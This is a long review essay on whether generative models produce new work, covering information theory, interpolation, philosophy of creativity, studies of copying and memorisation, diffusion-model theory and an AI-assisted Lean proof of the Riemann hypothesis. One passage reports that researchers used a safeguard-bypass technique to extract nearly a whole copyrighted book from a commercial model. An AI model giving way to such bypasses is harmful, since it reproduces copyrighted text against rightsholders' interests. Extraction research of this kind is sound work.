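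Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, examine a more precise version of the argument. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data, written $K$, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If a program $f$ turns an input $x$ into an output $f(x)$, then

$$K(f(x))\le K(x)+K(f)+c$$

where $c$ is a constant. By this measure, running a short program on a short input can't produce much information. Yet AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess from only the rules and a learning procedure, both of which are simple to describe. After thousands of hours of computing, its weights held megabytes of information, which enabled it to play better than any human.

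Finzi and colleagues conclude that Kolmogorov complexity does not account for the amount of computation required. Someone with unlimited time could work out from the rules everything AlphaZero learned, but nobody has unlimited time. The paper therefore proposes epiplexity, a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

In one experiment, researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, each containing 0 or 1, and applied a rule 48 times. Each time, the rule updated every cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers then trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With one rule, the models soon learned everything there was to learn. With another, they made no progress because they couldn't distinguish the results from random ones. With a third, they kept improving slowly, a sign that the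 rows contained a lot of structure. All three rules are lists of eight entries, so a rule's length doesn't determine how much there is to learn from its results.

This shows that a simple recipe can completely determine its consequences and those consequences can still be new to anyone who has to work them out. It doesn't show that computation produces anything valuable.

### What processing data can't add

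A result called the data processing inequality sets a real limit. Let $W$ be something unknown about the world, $X$ the data we have, and $Y$ what a model produces. If $W$ can affect $Y$ only through $X$, then

$$I(Y;W)\le I(X;W)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much, on average, learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and a witness reports the result correctly 90% of the time. The report then contains about 0.53 bits of information about the toss, and a full bit would settle it. However long a model spends summarising the report or reasoning about it, its output will never contain more than 0.53 bits about the coin. A second, independent and equally reliable witness would raise the total to about 0.74 bits.

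For the same reason, a model whose training data end in June can guess who won an election in November, but on average its guesses can't be better than the data allow. More reasoning can help it use the data fully, but can't replace news of the result.

The inequality concerns facts that could have been otherwise, so it doesn't limit proofs. Whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms isn't such a fact, and the data don't need to carry information about it. The inequality doesn't limit poems either, because a poem can be new without telling us an unknown fact. Designs are a mixed case. A model may propose a bridge shape that nobody has drawn before, but whether the bridge will stand depends on the strength of steel, and that information must come from somewhere.

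Data can also contain information about the world that nobody has noticed. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson read two groups of papers that rarely cited each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and the other that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, have unusually viscous blood. He suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, and a later trial gave this some support.

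*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Better representations or a longer search can make more of the consequences of fixed data accessible, while observations and experiments can supply new information. The inequality sets the same limit for every method, so we can't use it to predict which one will find a useful pattern. Once a model can search the web, read a sensor or see experimental results, the inequality must account for that data as well as the original data.

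People face the same limit. Herbelot says Peter Higgs and colleagues invented a new particle "out of thin air" in 1964, but they were trying to solve a problem in existing physics. Nobody knew the particle existed until experiments at CERN detected it in 2012.

### Is it only interpolation?

Sceptics often say that models only interpolate, meaning that they fill in the gaps between their training examples. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) tests this claim using a standard definition of interpolation. A new point is an interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training points, the set of all their weighted averages. For three points on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the triangle between them.

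With many dimensions, new points almost never lie in the hull. A point is outside if any one of its coordinates is outside the range of the training data. If the chance of this is 1% for each of 1,000 independent coordinates, only about one new point in 23,000 will be within range on all of them. For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, it takes roughly $2^{d/2}/d$ training points before a new point is likely to lie in the hull. That is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions.

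Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They used a trained network to represent each photograph in a large collection as 512 numbers. When they used 10 of these numbers, 90% of new photographs were in the hull of the training photographs, but when they used 30, only 1% were.

By this definition, networks do more than interpolate, but the definition has little to do with novelty. Slightly brightening a few pixels in a training photograph could easily move it outside the hull, and nobody would call the result a new creation.

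Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that whether a new point lies between the training points depends on the coordinates. Suppose two training points lie on a circle, at 0° and 90°. A new point on the circle at 45° is between them if we describe each point by its angle. But if we use horizontal and vertical positions, the hull is the straight line between the two training points, and the new point isn't on it.

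Bonnasse-Gahot looked for simpler coordinates of this kind by compressing the last hidden layer of several image classifiers. Eight numbers, or sometimes four, could replace the layer's 128 activations with almost no loss of accuracy, and in these coordinates most new images did lie in the hull. Closeness to training examples predicted correct answers better than being in the hull did. This is good evidence that the classifiers worked by interpolation in a looser sense. However, they only sorted images into ten categories, which is a much simpler task than writing a story.

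A generative model's output may be new even if the model does interpolate. The midpoint between two chairs could be a chair that nobody has made. Levin (2026), in *Epistemology of Generative AI*, goes further and argues that "interpolation" is the wrong description. On this account, meaningful texts and images occupy only a thin, smooth region of the space in which a model works, much as the Earth's surface is a thin part of the space around it. Interpolation fills gaps in a region that is already known, but a model has to find this region during training. It then generates an output by moving through the region to a point that need not match any training example.

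Levin is right that a learned space can contain far more than the training examples, but the size of the space matters less than Levin suggests. Most points in a very large space are noise, so the quality of the output depends on the small region that isn't noise, which the model learned from human work. Levin also compares the possible outputs to the real numbers and the training data to the integers, but there are only finitely many texts of a given length.

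Levin accepts that the same process produces both creative ideas and false statements, and that we can tell them apart only by checking them against the world. This fits the data processing inequality, because moving through a learned space can produce a plausible claim but can't add evidence that it is true.

In Boden's terms, Levin considers generative AI mainly exploratory. Herbelot agrees that models explore, but thinks they can do nothing more. On this view, training fixes the properties a network can represent, and these form a box. The box contains infinitely many points, but the network can't add a dimension to it the way people can. For example, if a reliable colleague misses a weekly meeting without a word, we may wonder whether they have won the lottery, although lotteries have nothing to do with how we normally think about meetings. In *The Mimesis of Difference*, Mácha similarly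 attributes current models' limits to their fixed training set, and regards their works as human-created with AI assistance.

Fixed weights don't imply a fixed set of ideas. A computer's processor is fixed too, yet it can run programs its designers never thought of. A language model can define a new term at the start of a text and use it in the rest without any change to its weights. Whether models ever introduce useful new concepts this way is an empirical question.

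### Does creation need an agent?

Many philosophers think that making something new and valuable isn't enough for creativity. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, discuss an example from Berys Gaut in which somebody knocks over paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful, original picture. Gaut says that the person wasn't creative, since the picture was pure luck. He says the same of a tree that grows an elegant canopy, because a tree has no beliefs or desires. Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, claim that whatever is creative must come from the right kind of process. They point out that calling a sunset creative sounds like nonsense, and that "creative" is a term of praise, which we don't give for accidents.

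This suggests a better argument than the one about inputs and outputs:

1. Creating something requires acting intentionally.
2. Acting intentionally requires mental states such as intentions.
3. Generative models have no such states.
4. Therefore generative models don't create anything.

Helliwell (2024) sets out an argument of this kind in *Creativity, Agency, and AI* and finds it less straightforward than it looks. Interpretationists would dispute the third premise if crediting a model with intentions is the best way to predict what it does. But some defenders say models lack more than intentions. In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Brainard accepts that AI may produce new and valuable things but argues that creativity also requires curiosity, a motivation to find things out.

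Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig think that much of what an expert designer knows is in the hands and can't be put into words, so nobody can put it in a prompt. In a documentary they describe, the architect Frank Gehry dislikes a model of one of his buildings before he can say why, and decides to keep looking at it and be irritated by it until he knows what to change. They compare somebody who has a chatbot write a chapter to a politician who gives a ghostwriter a few highlights for a memoir. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that the person who writes the prompt is the author. But a ghostwriter does write the book, so it doesn't show that the chatbot created nothing.

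Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, draws on Martin Heidegger, who thought that people understand the world through what matters to them. Nothing matters to a model in this way. It can assign 60% probability to one interpretation and 40% to another, but Shakeri argues that it can't recognise when a situation calls for commitment instead of probabilities, or question the goal that its training optimises. An artist does both when they abandon a successful style because it has come to seem false. If creation at its best involves such choices, producing good work in a given style falls short of it. But most human designers and songwriters also work to someone else's brief, and we don't usually deny that they create things.

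In Gaut's spilled paint example, the picture on the canvas is original, even though nobody created it in his sense. If models are like the spilled paint, the agency argument shows that they aren't creative, but their output could still be new.

Models produce usable pictures again and again, so comparing their output to an accident doesn't work very well either. Peter Langland-Hassan suggests that creativity requires the producer to be tuned, like a guitar. A guitar tuned to a chord sounds harmonious whenever someone strums it, and this is no accident, even if the player has no particular chord in mind. On this view, training tunes a network as experience tunes a songwriter whose best ideas arrive unplanned.

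We could still give all the credit to the people who designed, trained and prompted the model. Pearson and colleagues reply that none of these people can foresee what the model will produce. That reply is weak because human creators often can't foresee their own work either. Kronfeldner even argues that an idea can't be creative if its maker foresaw it from the start. A better reply is that the human contribution varies. A person who rewrites a prompt fifty times and rejects most of the results has contributed far more than one who types "a nice picture".

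Pearson and colleagues propose that something is creative if it has the ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not by chance. On this view, intentions are good evidence of creativity but not a requirement for it. This explains our judgement about the spilled paint, since the person who knocked it over probably couldn't do it again. It also lets them count evolution as creative because of its long record. But they also say that the ability must work towards goals. Evolution has none, so either it isn't creative or the condition is too strict.

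They also point out that the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books and news since about 2017. This is weak evidence that people consider AI creative, because the phrase can also mean AI for use in creative work. Their account doesn't depend on this evidence. If creativity is an ability, a single striking picture or poem is little evidence of it, and we have to look at what a model produces over many attempts and how much of it was already in the training data.

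## How much of a model's output is copied, recombined or new

To find out whether a sentence was already in a model's training data, researchers usually have a computer search the data for short stretches of the model's output, because nobody can read trillions of tokens.

### Counting new word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n words or tokens, and the n-gram novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that never occur in the training text. Suppose the training text is "the cat sat on the mat" and "the dog slept on the sofa", and a model writes "the dog sat on the sofa". Only one of its five pairs of neighbouring words, "dog sat", is new, so its novelty is 20% for n = 2. Its novelty is 50% for n = 3 and 100% for n = 4. The same sentence can therefore count as mostly copied or entirely new, depending on n.

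High n-gram novelty scores are also easy to get for long sequences. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, and no training text contains more than a tiny fraction of them, so a program that picked tokens at random would score almost 100%. N-gram novelty therefore tests only whether a text is a word-for-word copy, and a score means little until we compare it with the score of human writing.

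R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues made this comparison in "How Much Do Language Models Copy from Their Training Data?", first released in 2021. They used a set of tests called RAVEN to compare the output of four models, the largest of which was GPT-2, with human text that the models had not trained on. The models' text was less novel than the human text in short sequences, but at least as novel in longer sequences and in the structure of whole sentences. The models still sometimes copied long passages, some of more than 1,000 words. GPT-2's new sentences were mostly grammatical but fairly often contradicted themselves.

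In 2024, William Merrill and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the Pythia models, whose training text is public. They used a search tool called Rusty-DAWG, which can look up sequences of any length. The models' text was more novel than human text for sequences of up to four tokens and less novel for longer ones. Larger models and less random sampling both reduced novelty. The two studies used different models and different training text, so neither result necessarily holds for language models in general.

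Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, used a range of lengths instead of choosing one. For each length L, they calculated the share of a text's words that lie outside every matching sequence of L or more words. Their Creativity Index is the sum of these shares. In the sofa example, the share is zero for L = 2, because every word belongs to a matching pair. It is a third for L = 3, because the first two words are left over, and 100% for L = 4.

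The researchers compared professional writers and famous speakers with five models, including ChatGPT, and looked for matches in 900 million web documents. The human index was higher than the models' by 52% for novels, 31% for poems and 115% for speeches, or 66% on average. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference. When close paraphrases also counted as matches, the gap for novels roughly doubled, so some of the models' new wording restated familiar content. The models' borrowed phrases also came from fewer documents. Matching half the words of a text took about 41 documents for human writing and only 13 for the models'.

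The index is narrower than its name suggests. It scores *The Hunger Games* 35% higher than *Twilight*, but this reflects the phrasing of the two novels and is very little evidence of which story is more inventive. The human texts were also well above average, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, and most people's everyday writing would presumably score lower than Hemingway too.

### Tracing and extracting training text

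A low score shows that some phrases are not new, but it doesn't show where they came from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds the training documents that contain them. It works with the OLMo models, whose developers have published all their training data, and searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about four and a half seconds. In one test, a model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the same words in hobbit fan fiction. In another, a model solved a mathematics competition problem, and one line of its calculation appeared word for word in data from later in its training.

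Liu and colleagues point out that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output. Many people have written "I'm going on an adventure", and the model might have produced it without that story. OLMoTrace can also miss real copying. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, and for longer snippets OLMoTrace fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Renaming variables doesn't change what the code does, so a copied program can still have high n-gram novelty.

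We can also try to make a model copy. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that they would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this across a large collection of books. For the probability to exceed one half, a model must give the correct token a probability of about 98.6% at a typical step, because 0.986 to the 50th power is about 0.5. Ordinary guessing could hardly do that for long stretches of a novel. Even the largest models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and the first Harry Potter novel.

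Commercial chatbots' safeguards against reproducing training text don't always work. In "Extracting Books from Production Language Models" (2026), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues recovered about 77% of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro by asking it to continue the text. With a technique for getting around the safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost the whole book. GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%.

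These experiments show what a model can reproduce, but most users aren't trying to extract its training text. In "Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models" (2025), Michael Aerni and colleagues studied ordinary requests, such as writing a letter or a tutorial. They counted passages of at least 50 characters that also appeared on the web. For some kinds of request, these passages made up as much as 15% of popular chatbots' output, while text that people wrote for the same tasks overlapped with the web much less. In the worst cases, the chatbot's whole answer was already online. Models therefore copy some of their text but not most of it, and a user can't easily tell which parts are copied.

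### Is the new text any good?

Randomly chosen tokens are new but worthless, so several researchers have measured quality as well. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, combine the share of unseen n-grams, $o$, with a quality score between 0 and 1, $q$, by taking their harmonic mean:

$$\text{novelty}=\frac{2oq}{o+q}$$

The harmonic mean of novelty and quality is high only when both are high. If 90% of a text's n-grams are new but its quality is 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5.

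One study tested OLMo and Pythia models on story endings, lines of poetry and practical problems that call for an unusual use of household objects. Models that had only learned to predict text usually scored below the human-written answers. Larger models did better, mainly because their answers were of higher quality. The one model with further training as an assistant outscored people on poetry, with similar quality and many more new n-grams, but scored much lower than people on the household-object problems. GPT-4o rated the quality of the answers, and its ratings agreed only moderately with human ratings.

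Raising the temperature setting, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen, produced more new sequences. This raised the combined score up to a point, beyond which the loss of quality lowered it. Asking for originality also tended to lower quality.

The two studies disagree about whether the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant makes its output less new. Lu and colleagues found that training on human preferences lowered the Creativity Index by 30%, or by 9% if paraphrases counted as matches. Padmakumar and colleagues found that their assistant wrote more new n-grams than the model it came from. They suggest that the results differ because they searched the models' own training data, while Lu and colleagues searched a general collection of web pages. If so, an assistant could have moved towards phrases that are common on the web without copying more of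 its own training text. But Padmakumar and colleagues compared only one pair of models.

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) define an expression as creative if it is original, makes sense by itself and fits its context. They collected 8,618 judgements from 26 professional writers on expressions in passages from *New Yorker* fiction and in passages that models had written from summaries of the same stories. The writers were more likely to judge an expression creative if it had higher n-gram novelty, but they judged expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty not creative about 91% of the time.

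A writer praised "Even when you're here, you're not here" for what it revealed about a couple, although its word sequences are very common. GPT-5 described a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs", which is certainly new, but the writers thought it didn't fit. In text from the two OLMo models, expressions with higher n-gram novelty were less likely to suit their context. Human text didn't show this pattern, presumably because people had a reason for their unusual phrases.

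The odds that an expression counted as creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for the human authors. This part of the study used only five passages from each model and compared them with writing published in the *New Yorker*. Both models are more than a year old. The general conclusion about the measure is more secure than the ranking because it doesn't depend on how good any particular model is.

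### Why a perfect image generator would only copy

With images, we can work out exactly what a model would produce if its training succeeded completely. To train a diffusion model, a program adds noise to pictures and the network learns to recover the originals. (As Tewari explains, networks often predict the noise instead, but we can calculate either one from the other.) Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, give the formula for the best possible guess. If $x$ is the noisy picture, $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the training pictures and $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, the guess with the smallest average squared error is

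$$m_\sigma(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(-\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)}$$

This is a weighted average of the training pictures, and the weight $w_i$ is the probability that $x$ came from picture $i$. The exact "score" in theory papers is the guess minus the noisy picture, divided by $\sigma^2$.

Suppose that each picture is a single number and that the training set contains only +1 and −1. The formula then simplifies to

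$$m_\sigma(x)=\tanh\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1. With a lot of noise, the curve is shallow, and the best guess for a point near the middle is close to 0. As the noise vanishes, the curve approaches a step, and the best guess approaches +1 for any positive number and −1 for any negative one.

To generate a picture, the program starts with a point made of noise and moves it towards the current guess as it lowers $\sigma$. If it halves $\sigma$ at each step, it moves the point halfway to the guess each time. Starting from 0.5, we get the following.

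| Noise $\sigma$ | Current point | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The next point is 0.93, and the sequence continues towards +1. If we start from a negative number, we end at −1. The program produces something else only if it starts at exactly 0, which has probability zero when the starting point is continuous random noise.

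The same happens with real photographs. As the picture gets closer to one training image, that image's weight grows and pulls the picture more strongly towards it. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) conclude in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that anything original in a diffusion model's output must come from its failure to reach the goal of its training. The sceptic's claim that the system can only return what people put in is true of a model that reaches this goal perfectly, but false of real models because they fall short of it.

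### When real networks copy

Real networks copy their training data if the training set is small enough. Dodson and colleagues trained one network on 1,000 small photographs and another on 50,000. They counted an output as memorised if it was more than three times closer to one training picture than to any other. By this test, the first network memorised 92.2% of its outputs and the second memorised none.

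One network then took over from the other for part of the process. When the network trained on 50,000 pictures replaced the one trained on 1,000 in only the middle range of noise, copying stopped. The reverse swap in that range raised copying from zero to 92.2%. Swapping the networks at high or low noise made almost no difference. Whether the output is a copy or a new picture therefore seems to be decided after the rough layout forms but before the fine detail does.

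Whether a model memorises its training data also depends on how long it trains. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, cite two studies in which the number of training steps before a model starts to memorise grew in proportion to the size of the training set. If a model trained on 1,000 pictures started to memorise them after a day, one trained on a billion would take a million days, so developers of large models stop training long before then. In Marion and Wu's own experiments, larger networks started to memorise sooner.

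Marion and Wu think this largely explains why big diffusion models don't copy, but not why their pictures are any good. A model that produced pure noise would never copy either. They call the absence of copying "novelty" and resemblance to the real distribution of pictures "fidelity", and found that standard measures of picture quality don't distinguish the two. Comparing a model's pictures with its training set gave almost the same scores as comparing them with new photographs, even as the model went from making new pictures to copying its training pictures.

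Large models still copy some pictures that occur many times in their training data. In "Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had Stable Diffusion generate 500 images from the caption of each of 350,000 heavily duplicated training pictures. They found near-copies of 109 of the pictures, or about 0.03%, though even one copied photograph may matter to the person in it.

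### How patches mix

Kamb and Ganguli explain how convolutional networks produce new pictures. These networks apply the same small filters all over a picture, so their guess for each pixel depends only on the pixels around it (locality), and shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount (translation symmetry). The perfect solution has neither property, so these networks can't reach it.

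A training set of two pictures, each with two pixels, shows what locality does. The pictures are (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and the noisy picture is (0.5, −0.3). The perfect denoiser looks at both pixels together, and its guess for each of them is

$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The sum is 0.2, which is positive, so both pixels move to +1 and we get back a training picture. Now suppose each pixel has its own denoiser, which takes only that pixel as input. The estimates are $\tanh(x_1/\sigma^2)$ and $\tanh(x_2/\sigma^2)$, so the first pixel moves to +1 and the second to −1. The result, (+1, −1), was not in the training set. If the starting noise is symmetrical and independent between pixels, half of all outputs will be new.

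In a more realistic case, Kamb and Ganguli use one all-black and one all-white picture as the training set and let each pixel depend only on the three-by-three block around it. The results are black and white patterns in which every pixel has the majority colour of its block. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture, even though the training set has only two pictures.

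Translation symmetry alone adds less. A network with this symmetry but without locality would only produce shifted copies of its training images. Combined with locality, the symmetry lets a patch from one corner of a training image appear anywhere in a new one. Kamb and Ganguli call the results patch mosaics. In Boden's terms this is combinational creativity, and the popular claim that a model only rearranges what people made is close to literally true here. But the patches shrink as the image forms, to less than about five pixels wide in the last stages. We could probably rebuild most human paintings from pieces that small taken from other people's paintings.

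Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory's predictions of individual pictures by giving their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and comparing the results. They used small pictures of digits, clothes, faces and common objects. The median r², which would be 1 for a perfect prediction, was roughly 0.9 or higher for every set. However, they had to measure the formula's patch size in the trained networks.

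The theory also explains a well-known fault of image generators. Networks trained on pictures of clothes sometimes produced trousers with three legs, and the formula predicted the same trousers from the same noise. When the legs take shape, the network works out each part of the picture from only a few pixels around it, so nothing keeps the number of legs at two.

The prediction is worse for networks with attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect each other. For one such network, the median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a prediction that the network would copy. The network often seemed to turn the predicted mosaic into a recognisable object, and the theory doesn't explain how. Popular image generators use attention and take text prompts, so we can't assume that they work mainly by mixing patches. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the theory to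 models that work with separate symbols. The extension succeeds for models whose noise replaces symbols at random. For models that hide symbols and fill them in again, locality and symmetry aren't enough, so the paper adds assumptions about the network and its training.

### Two networks, one face

If a generated picture were a collage of particular training photographs, a network trained on different photographs should produce a different picture. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* by training two networks on sets of face photographs with no pictures in common, then starting both from the same noise.

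When trained on up to 100 photographs each, the two networks reproduced their own training pictures, so their outputs differed from each other. With 1,000 photographs each, their outputs resembled training photographs but had distorted parts. With 100,000 each, the networks produced nearly identical faces that no longer resembled anything in either training set.

This is strong evidence against the simple form of the collage theory, since the face didn't depend on which photographs a network had seen. It is compatible with Kamb and Ganguli's account, because two large sets of faces probably contain much the same small patches. The networks had learned something closer to a general description of how faces look. The pictures were new in that they weren't copies, but the second network's face was hardly new, because the first network had already made it.

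### Similar answers from different models

Different language models can also give similar answers. In "Artificial Hivemind" (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 real requests with no single right answer and studied how models responded to a sample of them. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers described time as a river or, less often, as a weaver.

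They also turned each answer into a vector and measured how similar the vectors were, with 1 as the highest possible score. For 79% of the requests, a model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8, although the settings allowed plenty of randomness. The average similarity between different models' answers was between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. A user who consults several chatbots for a range of ideas may therefore get less variety than expected.

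Lu and colleagues found something similar with GPT-4. They didn't have its training data, so they searched for its phrases in text by three other models, from Google, Meta and Mistral. The human novelists' index was 30% higher than GPT-4's by this measure, which means GPT-4 shared more phrases with the other models than the novelists did.

Kwon and Zou got more varied metaphors for time when they left out the chat template, so the training text doesn't explain all of the sameness. The weights can produce more variety than users normally see, and the training that makes a model a helpful assistant seems to reduce that variety.

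These studies compare outputs with one another, a kind of novelty that n-gram novelty does not measure. A metaphor could consist entirely of new word sequences and still be the one that every other model offers. Using a model can also make people's writing more alike. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, some writers could get story ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged their stories more creative on average than those of writers without this help, but the stories were also more like each other.

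### New research ideas

Research ideas are a harder test than metaphors because experts can say whether an idea is new and can try it out. In "Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?" (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write proposals, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write others on the same topics. A model rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing which ones people had written.

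On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference was statistically significant, and the model's ideas seemed only slightly less feasible. But to find these ideas, the model had to generate 4,000 first drafts on a topic, of which only about 200 were not duplicates. The researchers also thought some participants had not submitted their best ideas, since most had come up with theirs on the spot.

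Reviewers can judge an idea's novelty only against the papers they know. In "All That Glitters is Not Novel" (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi therefore asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research proposals written by models. The experts concluded that 24% of the proposals paraphrased the method of an existing paper or borrowed heavily from one. The wording was different, so a search for matching n-grams would have found little. Some of the ideas that impressed reviewers in the earlier study may have had similar sources, which those reviewers were not asked to look for.

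Si, Hashimoto and Yang then tested whether the ideas worked. For "The Ideation-Execution Gap" (2025), 43 researchers each received a human or a model idea at random, spent more than 100 hours carrying it out, and wrote a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones. The model's ideas lost their lead, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

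A proposal can seem original partly because nobody has yet found its flaws. Once reviewers could see the experiments, they noticed missing comparisons and weak results that the proposals hadn't revealed. The human ideas also lost some of their appeal, but the people who proposed them had probably rejected more of the unworkable ones beforehand. The AI proposals all came from models of 2024 or early 2025, which had no chance to run experiments and revise their ideas. The studies are good evidence about first impressions of novelty, but much weaker evidence about what a system can find when it can test its own ideas.

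## AI discoveries as a test of new creation

Expert reviewers can overrate a research idea because they don't know the paper it came from, or because nobody has tried it yet. A solution to a famous open problem largely avoids both difficulties. If mathematicians have failed for decades to find an answer, a model can't have copied it from its training data. And if a computer or a laboratory experiment can check the answer, its value doesn't depend on a reader's taste.

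The problem needs to be famous, because a model that answers an obscure question may only be repeating a forgotten paper. That is much less likely with a question that every number theorist knows. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but that some of these had been solved years earlier.

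### What a proof checker checks

Many of the recent results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A simple example is the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, where an even number is defined as twice a whole number. If the two numbers are 2m and 2n, their sum is 2(m + n), which is also twice a whole number. In Lean, the definition, the theorem and each step are written as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof and however they found it.

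The kernel can't check whether a definition is the right one, so people still have to read the definitions. If somebody had mistakenly defined "even number" as "whole number", the kernel would still accept the proof, but the theorem would no longer be about even numbers.

Where there is no Lean proof, people have to read the whole argument. In *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, Johnson describes how 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers for a project called First Proof. Across four AI systems, seven of the ten problems received a passing grade.

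### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann suggested that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. If so, the number of primes up to any given size stays very close to an estimate that is easy to calculate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean.

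A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Alpöge used the formal statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, where experts had vetted it, instead of writing his own. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof, so an error in one checker alone could not have let a false proof through.

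Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, traces the argument back to Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used to prove a similar hypothesis about equations in finite number systems. The method depends on how many times a polynomial vanishes at a point. For example, (x − 3)² vanishes twice at 3. A polynomial of degree $d$, unless it is zero everywhere, has at most $d$ zeros if we count repeats. If it vanishes at least $M$ times at each of $N$ points, then

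$$NM\le d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\le \frac{d}{M}$$

If a polynomial of degree 100 vanishes ten times at every solution of an equation, then the equation has at most ten solutions.

It isn't clear what vanishing several times would mean for ordinary whole numbers. According to Alpöge's note, Claude came up with the decisive idea, which was to imitate such vanishing with a long chain of theta lifts. Theta lifts are an existing technique for turning functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another.

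Alpöge contributed a great deal too. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which the search began in a simpler setting and Alpöge guided it to one where two ideas might work together. The note's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge wrote, however, that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Golden's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026).

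The method and the technique were both old, so the idea credited to Claude is at least a new combination. It seems to be more than that, since somebody had to see that theta lifts could replace repeated zeros. Opinions differ on how original the whole proof is. The Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to explain its "new ideas". Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, points out that nobody has yet drawn general lessons from it and doubts that it is technically innovative.

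It is too early to settle this, because nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the proof from beginning to end. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the written version is about 60,000 pages long and that the earlier figure of over 250,000 was a joke.

### An exotic sphere

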